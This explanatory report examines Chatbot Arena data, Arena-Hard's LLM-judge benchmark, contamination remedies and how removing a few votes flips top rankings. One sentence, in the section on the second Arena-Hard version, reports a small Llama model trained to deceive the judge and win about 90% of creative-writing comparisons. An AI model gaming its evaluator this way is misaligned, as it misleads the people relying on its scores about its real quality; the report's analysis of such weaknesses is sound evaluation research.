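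They also tested the data by tuning Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, on two selections from it. One contained 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other contained 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by user votes. They compared the resulting models with Vicuna-7B, which was trained on ShareGPT, another collection of chatbot conversations. They used two benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores open-ended answers out of 10.

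| Model | Training text (tokens) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before tuning | – | 42.4% | 3.95 |
| Tuned on OpenAI and Anthropic answers | 33 million | 47.7% | 6.03 |
| Tuned on open models' answers | 19 million | 45.0% | 5.86 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million | 49.8% | 6.17 |

Training on the first selection brought the model close to Vicuna-7B with less than a tenth as much text. Zheng and colleagues attributed the second selection's lower results to the quality of the open models' answers. On MT-Bench, though, the difference between the two selections is small compared with the improvement either made over the untuned model. The second selection also had less text, so answer quality may not explain the whole difference.

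Zheng and colleagues warned that the conversations might include questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, in which case the tuned models had trained on some of the test questions. They also had not removed near-identical prompts, and some groups of prompts followed a single template so closely that a script may have submitted them.

The collection was also less useful for predicting later arena prompts. About 78% of its conversations were in English, but by January 2025 English had fallen to 56.5% of arena prompts. The share of Chinese prompts changed faster, reaching 16.4% in March 2024, when Chatbot Arena introduced a Chinese ranking, and returning to 6.2% in January 2025. A company that receives prompts every day can follow such changes, while one that trains on a public release has to wait for the next one.

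*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) analyzes the English part of the collection and describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, often starting with adversarial or explicit prompts. That description may not fit the ordinary chats, but it is a reason not to treat the collection as a record of everyday chatbot use.

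A developer can also train a model for the arena without real votes. *Arena Learning* (2024) describes using a simulated arena, WizardArena, to train a 7-billion-parameter model, WizardLM-β, over several rounds. The simulation ranked existing models in much the same order as real voters did, but the gaps between their scores were larger. GPT-4o led Llama 2 70B by 169 points on the real arena, where it would be expected to win 73% of their battles, and by 295 points in the simulation, where it would be expected to win 84%.

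### Three models, three mixes of data

Singh and colleagues tested more directly how much a developer gains by training on arena data. They trained three copies of the 7-billion-parameter base model behind Cohere's Command family by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts.

Arena battles supplied none of the first copy's training data, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, math, code and multilingual examples. Each copy trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128.

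Each copy then answered the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and GPT-4o compared the copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The table shows the win rates converted into points on Arena's scale, as if GPT-4o's choices were votes.

| Arena data | Arena examples (approx.) | Win rate | Points relative to Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
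| 30% | 50,000 | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 116,000 | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The model with the most arena data did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, while the model with none lost three comparisons out of four. Each win rate has a margin of about four percentage points, so the jump from 23.5% to 42.7% is too large to come from a lucky choice of prompts. But the researchers trained only one model on each mix, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

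The study's abstract reports a gain of "up to 112%", the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. That percentage depends heavily on the starting point. The same improvement in odds would raise a model from 50% to about 76%, a relative increase of only 53%, although the gain is 204 points in both cases.

Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they did not optimize the training and because some companies may have five to ten times as much arena data. More data would probably help, but with diminishing returns. The first 50,000 arena examples raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and the next 66,000 added only 7.

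MMLU scores dipped slightly but did not fall steadily as the amount of arena data increased. Singh and colleagues conclude that the arena gains do not carry over to broader abilities. MMLU scores are weak evidence for this because the test mostly measures whether a model knows the right answer. A model can get better at explaining, organizing or choosing what to include without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. Open-ended prompts from people outside the arena would have been a better test.

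### Other explanations for the gain

Singh and colleagues do not say which models wrote the answers in their arena data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate those answers, and one of the two models in a battle may be much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model. If the training data included answers from stronger models, some of the gain came from imitating them, and those models' answers to prompts from elsewhere might have helped just as much. If many of the answers came from OpenAI models, GPT-4o may also have preferred the tuned model's answers because they resembled its own.

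The researchers also call Arena-Hard a held-out test but do not describe removing its prompts, or close variants of them, from the training data. The test prompts came from the arena, so some could also be in the arena data.

Even so, overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Suppose the model won every comparison on a prompt that was in its training data and still won 23.5% of the others. Its win rate would reach 49.9% only if more than a third of the test prompts were in the training data. If 8% were, which is near the top of the range for prompts that repeated word for word from one month to the next, its win rate would rise by about six percentage points, less than a quarter of the gain.

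A large overlap is also less likely because LMSYS chose the Arena-Hard prompts in April 2024, and most of the arena conversations that Singh and colleagues list as sources are from later months. However, they do not specify which conversations they used for training.

The other training examples could matter more. The model with no arena data learned from Cohere's collection of instructions, math, code and multilingual tasks. If that collection contained few ordinary chatbot requests, almost any large set of chatbot conversations might have improved the results. The experiment shows that arena data helped more on this test than the examples it replaced, but not that it would help more than chatbot conversations from other sources.

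### Arena's objection

LMArena rejected the claim of a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena because the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, with no human votes. The objection is correct, and the 204-point gain is not a forecast of how much the model would gain on the public ranking.

The objection applies even more strongly to Cohere's online summary of the study, where Singh and colleagues write that the models were judged "on new battles that closely mimic the training data" and achieved win rates 20–30% higher. There were no new battles, and win rates rose by 19 and 26 percentage points, which is a much larger increase in relative terms.

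But Arena's founding team built Arena-Hard to predict the Arena ranking, and Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two. They argue that a model that improves on one should improve on the other.

However, that correlation comes from comparing different models and may not hold after a developer trains on arena data. A model that is better at everything will generally score higher on both Arena-Hard and the live arena, but one that has learned the habits a particular judge rewards may improve much more on Arena-Hard than with human voters. The experiment suggests that a gain on the live arena is likely but gives little idea of its size.

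Singh and colleagues could have tested this by entering the three models in the arena, where they were already running private variants in March 2025. With 1,000 votes each, the models' scores would have had margins of error of roughly ±18 points, narrow enough to detect a gain much smaller than 204. The test would also have used voters' time on models that nobody intended to release, which is the reason the researchers gave for testing only two copies of Aya Vision.

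### Improving a model or fitting it to the test

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) distinguishes training on the test set, after which a model can repeat the answers to those exact questions without being able to answer others, from training on the test task, where practice on the same kind of question may make the model better at it. Training on the test task can therefore be a legitimate way to improve a model. According to Dominguez-Olmedo, Arena's organizers see access to the data as a benefit because it helps providers respond to millions of people's preferences.

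The size of the gain partly supports this view. In the calculation for repeated prompts, memorized answers to 7% of prompts were worth about 10 points. If only a quarter of the 204-point gain carried over to the live arena, the model would still gain about 50 points, five times as much. Most of those points would have to come from prompts the model had not seen, so it would have learned something about arena requests in general.

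A model's gains from arena data might still be of little use outside the arena. Singh and colleagues note that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, roughly 2,000 English words. Training on such prompts does little to help a model check long contracts. Arena's voters also reward long and friendly answers, and a model trained on the answers they preferred could learn that style without becoming more accurate.

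Providers would still benefit from seeing arena prompts even if they were banned from training on them. They could use the prompts to decide how much math, code or Russian text to include in their other training data, or to write similar synthetic prompts. Singh and colleagues think that providers are probably using their arena data, but they have no direct evidence of how other companies do so.

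Dominguez-Olmedo considers it unfair that some providers can train on much more arena data than others. Limits on future data would not solve this, because companies would keep what they already have and the richest could buy similar data elsewhere. Dominguez-Olmedo proposes that Arena release all its data, so that every developer can train on the same prompts and votes.

Publishing every prompt would help small laboratories and researchers, but a company with models in the arena would still see each prompt before it was released. It would also let more models memorize answers to the questions that people keep asking. Equal access would make the ranking fairer between providers, but a model's score could still depend on how well it suits the arena rather than on how useful it is elsewhere.

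A better experiment could separate these possibilities. A researcher would tune three copies of one model on the same number of examples, one with no chatbot conversations, one with arena prompts, and one with prompts from another source, such as WildChat. The same strong model would write all the answers, and the researcher would remove any training prompt that closely resembled a test prompt. People would then compare the three copies, without knowing which was which, on new prompts from the arena and from another chatbot service.

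If the arena-trained copy and the WildChat-trained copy did equally well on both sets of test prompts, and both beat the first copy, the benefit would come from training on chatbot conversations in general. If the arena-trained copy beat the WildChat-trained one in 60% of comparisons on arena prompts but only 50% on the other prompts, it would have gained about 70 rating points on the arena alone. If it won more often on both sets, arena prompts would be better training material even for a model whose users never visit the site.

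Measuring a win rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 decisive votes, so comparing three pairs of models on two sets of prompts would take about 2,400. The researcher should also have experts check a sample of the answers for errors, because voters on both services may prefer the same style.

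## Arena prompts turned into fixed test sets

A developer who wants to compare new versions of a model every few days can't wait for thousands of people to vote on each one. Arena's founding team therefore built Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 arena prompts for which a language model judges the answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of testing one model at $20.

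Choosing the prompts was cheap too. A language model sorted them for about $500, and a smaller one could have done it for about $45. GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions written by experts, cost more than $120,000 to make.

### From 200,000 prompts to 500

Li and colleagues started with 200,000 arena prompts and removed duplicates, conversations with several messages and everything that was not in English. They selected the test set from the rest in four steps:

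1. A clustering program grouped prompts with similar embeddings into 4,000 topics.
2. GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for the seven properties that now define Arena's hard-prompt tag, and gave it one point for each.
3. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five, which left more than 500 topics.
4. They picked 250 of these topics at random and took two prompts from each.

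Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. The resulting test set leans towards technical work, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and gives common topics no more weight than rare ones, so it does not reflect the arena's mix of prompts.

To check the scoring, the researchers took 50 prompts at each score and compared the answers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won more often on prompts with higher scores. Demanding prompts therefore reveal the difference between a strong model and a weak one with fewer comparisons, which makes them suitable for a small test.

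The method also worked on prompts from another source, WildChat. Li and colleagues used it to build a set of 250 prompts, and the resulting ranking of models had 88.6% agreement with Arena's, compared with 36.4% for a ranking from 250 random WildChat prompts (the measure of agreement is described below).

### How the judge scores a model

Each model in Arena-Hard answers all 500 prompts, and the judge compares its answers with those of a fixed baseline model, not with those of the other models being tested. In the first version, the baseline was GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the usual judge was GPT-4-Turbo.

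The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the two answers and gives one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. It judges every pair twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, because judges can favour an answer for its position. This gives 1,000 verdicts per model.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), a study of the judge in the second version, explains that a slight preference counts as one win, a strong preference as three wins and a tie as half a win. Suppose a judge strongly prefers the new model in 100 verdicts, slightly prefers it in 400 and slightly prefers the baseline in 500. The new model has won half of the comparisons, but its weighted score is 700 / 1,200, or 58%.

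A Bradley-Terry regression turns the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline. A score of 50% means the judge rates the model about as good as the baseline.

### Agreement with human voters

Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models with Arena's English ranking of 13 April 2024. They measured separability, which is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, and agreement. For agreement, a pair counts as +1 if both rankings separate the two models in the same order, −1 if both separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking doesn't separate them.

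| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with Arena | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |

MT-Bench ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores were too imprecise to tell most of them apart. A developer choosing between two similar versions needs separability as well as a high correlation.

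The agreement figures make more sense as averages over the pairs that Arena could separate. They can't be averages over all pairs, although the paper describes them that way, because Arena separated only 85.8% of pairs and no test could score above that. If the figures cover only the separated pairs, Arena-Hard confidently gave the same order as the voters for about nine in ten of those pairs.

The 98.6% correlation that Singh and colleagues cite is from a narrower comparison. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts, after applying style control to both. The correlation was 94.9% when they applied style control only to Arena's ranking. The models also ranged from GPT-4-Turbo down to Vicuna-33B, and wide gaps in ability make a ranking easier to reproduce.

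Agreement depended heavily on the judge. It was 84.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus and 65.6% with Llama 3 70B. GPT-4-Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than voters did, and Anthropic's lower. Combining its verdicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's reduced this bias and raised agreement to 91.5%.

### Judges that reward style

A language-model judge that agrees with voters may also share their weaknesses. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, used Arena-Hard to study what such judges reward. They asked each judge for an overall preference and for separate preferences on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness.

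On average over four judges, a model's style score had a correlation of 0.999 with its overall score. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and only 0.11 for conciseness. This suggests that style influenced the overall score, but each judge gave all of its preferences together, so its overall preference for an answer could instead have raised the answer's style score.

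In a second, more convincing experiment, Feuer and colleagues made one kind of change at a time to all of the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, without synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

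These losses are relative, so a model with a score of 50% would drop to 43.5% after the factual errors, to 18.5% after the compression and to 2% after the change of tone.

The changes differ in size, since one false statement may affect a single sentence while sarcasm affects the whole answer. Many human voters would also reject an answer that insulted them. But on technical prompts, one wrong fact can make a whole solution useless, so a loss of 13% seems far too small. The compressed answers lost much more, even though the compression instructions required keeping every factual claim. Wu and Aji's human raters similarly rated answers with errors above answers that were too short.

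Feuer and colleagues also replaced the Arena-Hard prompts with questions from popular non-technical forums on Reddit, such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models hardly changed. They suggest that the judge's scores depend only modestly on the subject. Another possible reason is that models that are good at programming questions are often good at history questions too. The result raises doubts about how much choosing prompts carefully matters, although Li and colleagues found that random arena prompts gave a much worse ranking. Perhaps any set of demanding questions would work, as long as it leaves out greetings and vague requests.

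Style control can remove part of the problem. Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, which raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5% to 53.5%. With style control, the detailed answers scored 39.8%, slightly below the 41.7% for the model's ordinary answers.

The researchers concluded that nobody can game the controlled score through length or markdown. But the correction can go too far. When they told the model to use more markdown, its ordinary score rose by only 0.4 points, while its controlled score fell by 6.8. A model that uses a lot of formatting could therefore lose points even if the formatting had barely raised its ordinary score.

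A judge's choices also depend on more than length. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, tested this on 3,000 pairs of arena answers, with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as the judge. They predicted its choices from the lengths of the prompt and both answers, and from which models had written the answers. They then compared the prediction errors between answer pairs with similar text embeddings. If only length and model mattered, the errors of similar pairs would be unrelated.

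The errors followed a pattern. The more powerful version of the test gave a p-value of 0.0008. The p-value measures how surprising such a pattern would be if only length and model mattered. Two existing tests gave p-values of about 0.2 on the same data, so they did not detect the pattern.

This result means that correcting for length is not enough to explain a judge's choices, but it is not evidence of bias. A perfect judge's choices would also depend on something other than length and authorship, namely which answer was correct. The test doesn't show which features affected Mistral's choices, because an embedding reflects a text's subject, tone and content together, and the researchers did not adjust for formatting.

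### The second version

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 500 new hard prompts, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, and 250 prompts for creative writing. The baseline for the hard prompts is o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The baseline for creative writing is Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The documentation recommends Gemini 2.5 as the judge, with style control, and offers GPT-4.1 as an alternative.

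Scores from the two versions can't be compared, because the prompts, the baseline and the judge have all changed. A score of 50% used to mean that a model was as good as an early GPT-4, but on the new hard prompts it means as good as o3-mini.

Researchers still used Arena-Hard v2.0 throughout 2026, but not always with the same set-up, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. For creative writing, *SPARD* (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the baseline. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) had a judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language, with no baseline in its scoring instructions. *SPARD* also repeats the 98.6% correlation with human rankings, which Li and colleagues measured on the first version with a different judge and baseline.

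The judge's verdicts vary even when the set-up stays the same. Yorke kept the answers of GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini fixed and ran GPT-4.1 as the judge three times on the same day, at the setting that should minimize randomness. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of prompts switched between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another.

The overall score stayed stable because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Most changes were to close verdicts. When the judge had rated the answers equal, 43% of outcomes changed on a repeat, compared with about 5% when it had rated one answer much better. Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, so other pairs would probably show fewer changes.

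Small changes in score can still change a model's rank when many models have similar scores. Yorke ranked GPT-4.1 mini using Arena-Hard's scoring method and its published results for 27 other models, and the three identical runs put it in 11th, 7th and 11th place.

Telling the judge to put accuracy first did not change the overall result much. The score fell by half a point, and 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the normal instructions, about seven percentage points more than differed between identical runs. Yorke lacked an answer key for nearly all of the prompts, so it is unclear whether the new verdicts were more accurate.

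The fixed baseline is another limitation. Models 600 and 700 points ahead of the baseline on Arena's scale should win 96.9% and 98.3% of comparisons with it, a difference of about seven prompts out of 500. In direct battles, the same 100-point gap would give the better model 64% of the wins. As models improve, the test needs a stronger baseline, and each change makes the old scores harder to use.

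A model can also learn to deceive the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a small Llama model that won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons this way.

### How test prompts reach training data

Contamination can begin before anyone builds a test set from arena prompts, because companies can keep the prompts their models receive in battles. In April 2024 LMSYS published the 500 prompts it had selected for its test set, which made them available to every other developer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* also contains judgments of 72 models on all 500 prompts, which its licence allows anyone to reuse.

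Arena-Hard has no answer key to memorize, but a developer could have a strong model answer the 500 prompts and train their own model on those answers. In the earlier example, a model that won 70% of battles on prompts from its training data and 50% on others gained little overall because few live prompts repeated. On a published test, all the prompts could be in the training data, and the win rate would be 70%.

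Developers can try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for long runs of identical words. This catches copies but not paraphrases. For example, "How many r's are in strawberry?" and "Count the letter r in strawberry" share no run of words longer than "in strawberry".

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on paraphrased or translated benchmark questions. Word-overlap filters missed these versions, and a 13-billion-parameter model scored on par with GPT-4.

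Their own detection method used an embedding search to find the training examples closest to each test question, then used a strong language model to check whether any of them was the same question in different words. In two large public training collections, RedPajama-Data-1T and StarCoder-Data, they found overlap with 8% to 18% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

In 2025, Dunlap and colleagues searched arena prompts for benchmark questions using only the first of these steps. This made the search practical for hundreds of thousands of prompts, but it also meant that the search could match two questions with different answers.

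Both methods require access to the texts they check, and most leading companies keep their training data private. An outsider can show that a company had the opportunity to train on an Arena-Hard prompt, but usually can't show that it did.

### An overlap within one study

Researchers who use the same collection of votes for training and testing can also end up testing a model on prompts it was trained on. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) disclose a case of this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, which studies how much people would gain if a service chose the best answer for each user instead of always using the same model.

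The researchers first fitted a preference model to 115,396 English arena battles. It predicts a person's choice from the accuracy and style of the two answers, the models that wrote them, the prompt and the person's tastes. They then collected answers from ten language models to 4,916 arena prompts and predicted simulated users' preferences among them. Answers chosen according to the prompt alone beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's 54% of the time, compared with 65% for answers chosen according to both the prompt and the user's tastes.

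Fradkin and colleagues say that almost all of the 4,916 prompts came from battles in their data, and that the preference model had trained on most of those battles. Some of their later results are for "held-out" prompts, which were absent from the simulated users' voting histories, but most of these were probably in the preference model's training data.

The overlap probably had little effect on the results. The preference model has only 200 parameters and represents each prompt as three numbers, so it can't memorize thousands of individual prompts. The researchers could easily have avoided the overlap by drawing the 4,916 prompts from the 12,921 other battles they had set aside for testing.

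A greater concern is that the same preference model chose the answers and predicted how often users would like them, without new human votes. If it overestimates how much someone likes links, it will choose answers with links and then count them as wins. This could matter in another part of the study, where the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro about each user's tastes. Links accounted for 42% of the predicted gain there, but the preference model doesn't check whether a link works.

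### What the remedies cost

Organizers of a fixed test can reduce contamination in several ways, but each makes the test less open or its scores harder to compare.

| Remedy | Cost in openness | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the prompts | Outsiders can't check the prompts or verdicts | Small, as long as the set stays the same |
| Replace the set regularly | Small, if the organizers publish old sets | Old and new scores are on different scales |
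| Use only prompts newer than the training data | Small, but providers must disclose training dates | Models with different dates need different prompts |
| Remove prompts a provider has seen | Someone must inspect private logs | Each provider gets a different and smaller set |

Hiding the prompts stops the public from copying them, but not the companies whose models are being tested. To test a model that only its maker runs, the organizers have to send the prompts to the maker's servers. The organizers would need the company to promise not to store the prompts or train on them.

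Secrecy also makes it harder to find faults in the test. Yorke could rerun the judge, and Feuer and colleagues could swap the questions, because Arena-Hard's prompts and code were public. Outsiders can't repeat such checks on Scale AI's arena because they can't see the votes, though Scale AI presents confidentiality as a reason to trust the ranking.

Replacing the test set regularly is affordable. At Li and colleagues' prices, a new set costs between $45 and $500, and judging 28 models on it costs another $560. Comparing new models with older ones is harder, because a company may have withdrawn an older model, and then nobody can run it on the new prompts. Fradkin and colleagues, for example, could not replace Grok 4's incomplete answers because the model had been retired by the time they tried.

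Their study measured the ability of 105 models with version 2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. By November 2026 the index had reached version 5 and no longer scored any of these models. Organizers who replace a test set can keep old and new scores roughly comparable by running ten or so models on both sets. Running them on the new set would cost about $200.

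A date cut-off allows only prompts that people typed after a model's training data ended. It relies on companies to report that date correctly, and it doesn't exclude old questions that someone types again later. The organizers would also have to compare new prompts with older ones, preferably by meaning as well as wording.

Excluding prompts from before a model's training cut-off also shrinks the test. If 500 prompts are spread evenly over ten months and a model's training data ends after the sixth, only 200 remain, and the margin of error on a win rate near 50% grows from about 4 to 7 percentage points. To compare several models on the same prompts, the organizers have to use the latest cut-off among them.

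The most direct remedy is to remove the prompts that a provider has already received, but this is difficult with arena data because every prompt has gone to two models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of requests and Google 19.2%. With random pairing, (1 − 0.204 − 0.192)², or about 36%, of the prompts would have reached neither company. A set of 500 would shrink to about 180 for a comparison between these two companies, and further with each company added.

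The platform would also need complete logs, including private variants and follow-up messages. The remedy works only before publication, because any company can obtain the whole set afterwards.

A combination would probably work better than any single remedy. The organizers could choose recent prompts that resemble no earlier ones, keep them hidden for a few months, and publish them with all the answers and verdicts when the next set replaces them. Outsiders could then check the work, and developers could train on the old prompts, which would no longer count towards the ranking.

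## How few votes can change the top rank

The best models on Arena are often only a few points apart, so a handful of votes can decide which one ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would put a different model on top. They found that removing just two votes from a release of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top-ranked model.

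### The votes behind a lead

Suppose 1,000 people compare two models and A wins by 505 votes to 495. If six of A's voters had chosen B instead, B would have won by 501 to 499. It takes about twice as many removed votes to reverse the order, because each removal lowers A's total without raising B's. Removing 11 of A's votes puts B ahead by 495 to 494.

A larger dataset doesn't necessarily make a lead safer. If model A leads model B by 505 votes to 495, switching six votes from A to B reverses the order. Six switched votes are also enough if A leads by 50,005 to 49,995, even though there are 100 times as many votes.

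In a ranking of many models, some votes also count for more than others. One vote pulls a model's score up or down in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p is the chance of winning that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If a strong model is expected to beat a weak one 90% of the time, y − p is 0.1 for a win and −0.9 for a loss. For a loss to an equal opponent, it is only −0.5.

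Each vote matters less the more battles a model has. The average model in the Chatbot Arena release had about 1,800. If such a model is expected to win 80% of its battles, removing one loss raises its score by roughly 0.8 / (1,800 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.0028. That is about half a point on Arena's scale, so two votes can overturn a lead of about one point.

### Finding the votes

Nobody can test every possible set of votes, because there are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 of 57,000, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. Huang and colleagues instead adapted a method from *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), in which Broderick, Giordano and Meager used it to show that removing less than 1% of the data could reverse some results of high-profile economics studies.

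The method works in four steps:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between two chosen models would change if that vote counted slightly less. A formula gives this estimate without a new fit.
3. Sort the votes by this estimate and remove those that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
4. Fit the model again without them and check whether the order has changed.

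The program tests the top rank by comparing the leader with each other model, starting with the closest. It took less than three minutes on a laptop to check both first place and the top five in a dataset of about 50,000 votes.

A positive result is certain, because in the last step the researchers recalculate the ranking and see it change. A negative result is less certain, because the program adds up the effects of single votes and can miss a group of votes that matter much more together than separately. Even when the program finds a set, a smaller one may exist.

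### Results on each platform

Huang and colleagues tested several arenas, MT-bench (the older set of 80 questions) and two sports datasets. The table shows how many votes or games they removed to change the leader.

| Data | Judge | Votes or games | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
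| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Lower ranks on Chatbot Arena were just as easy to change. Removing three votes changed the top five. Removing one vote, a win by Gemini Pro over Mixtral-8x7B, made the two models swap 10th and 11th place.

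Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the test on seven of these datasets, both by removing votes and by reversing them. On MT-bench, they changed the top rank by removing 92 expert votes or reversing 46, the same two-to-one ratio as in the simple example. On Chatbot Arena, they changed it by removing five votes or reversing three.

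Their method sometimes found much larger sets of votes than the earlier study did. On WebDev Arena it removed 179 votes, while Huang and colleagues needed to remove only 18. Unless the two teams treated ties differently, 179 was far above the minimum, so these counts are best read as upper bounds.

The overall ranking was much more stable than the top place. After Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 carefully chosen Chatbot Arena votes, the new ranking had a correlation of about 0.985 with the old one, which by their measure means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Changing 30 randomly chosen votes had almost no effect.

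Removing a whole model changed the rankings more. Deleting the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. Arena keeps the old votes of the models it retires, so an ordinary retirement should be less disruptive.

### Does expert voting explain MT-bench's stability?

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but the percentages make the difference look larger than it is. MT-bench has six models, so the average model takes part in a third of all votes. The Chatbot Arena data have 64 models, so the average model takes part in about 3% of votes, and the votes that can move any one model are a much smaller share of the total.

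The number of votes needed to change the leader also depends on the size of its lead. When Huang and colleagues deleted the leader's closest rival from the Chatbot Arena data, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. When they deleted the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. That is still only 0.1% of the data, compared with 2.7% on MT-bench, but it is fairly close to the 92 votes they had to remove there.

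Neither human nor machine judges gave consistently more robust rankings, so this comparison was also inconclusive. The ranking based on a language model's judgments was slightly more robust than the human one on Chatbot Arena but less robust on MT-bench.

### The two decisive votes

Removing just two votes changes which model ranks first in Chatbot Arena. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models. Huang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which model ranked first before the removal. Removing a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second, behind GPT-4-1106-preview.

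In one battle, a user asked how to make Python classes that other people could install, and voted for a Vicuna-13B answer that broke off mid-sentence over the answer from GPT-4. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B to GPT-4's answer, though much of the list had little to do with C++. The researchers used GPT-5.1 as a judge, and it rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times. GPT-5.1 could be biased toward GPT-4 because both come from the same company, but the answers it rated lower had obvious faults.

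Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or been unsure. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the names of the two models and the result, not the content of the conversation, so any other loss by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13B would have had the same influence. A strong model will lose some battles to weak ones even if every voter is careful. The search selects the losses with the greatest effect, whether or not the voters made a mistake.

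### How this differs from sampling error

A confidence interval allows for random variation in who votes. Huang and colleagues instead took one fixed set of votes and looked for those whose removal would change the ranking most.

For comparison, they also removed 1% of each dataset at random, 100 times. The Chatbot Arena leader stayed first in 77 of the trials, and in 97 when they removed only 0.1%. The leaders of all the other datasets stayed first every time. This was a very easy test for tennis and MT-bench, where even the targeted search had to remove far more than 1% of the games or votes to change the leader.

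The random trials also indicate that the Chatbot Arena lead was very small. Removing a random 1% of votes shifts the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error. This changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, so the lead was probably only about 7% of a standard error. The two-vote result is therefore less alarming than it sounds, because the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, as a confidence interval would also have shown.

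With enough votes, a lead can be statistically clear and still depend on a small share of them. Suppose A beats B by 502,000 votes to 498,000. A's win rate is 50.2%, with a margin of error of only 0.1 percentage points, so voters very probably prefer A. Yet removing 4,001 of A's votes, or 0.4% of the total, would put B ahead. Collecting more votes narrows the margin of error, but if A keeps winning 50.2% of them, the share that must be removed to reverse the result stays about 0.4%.

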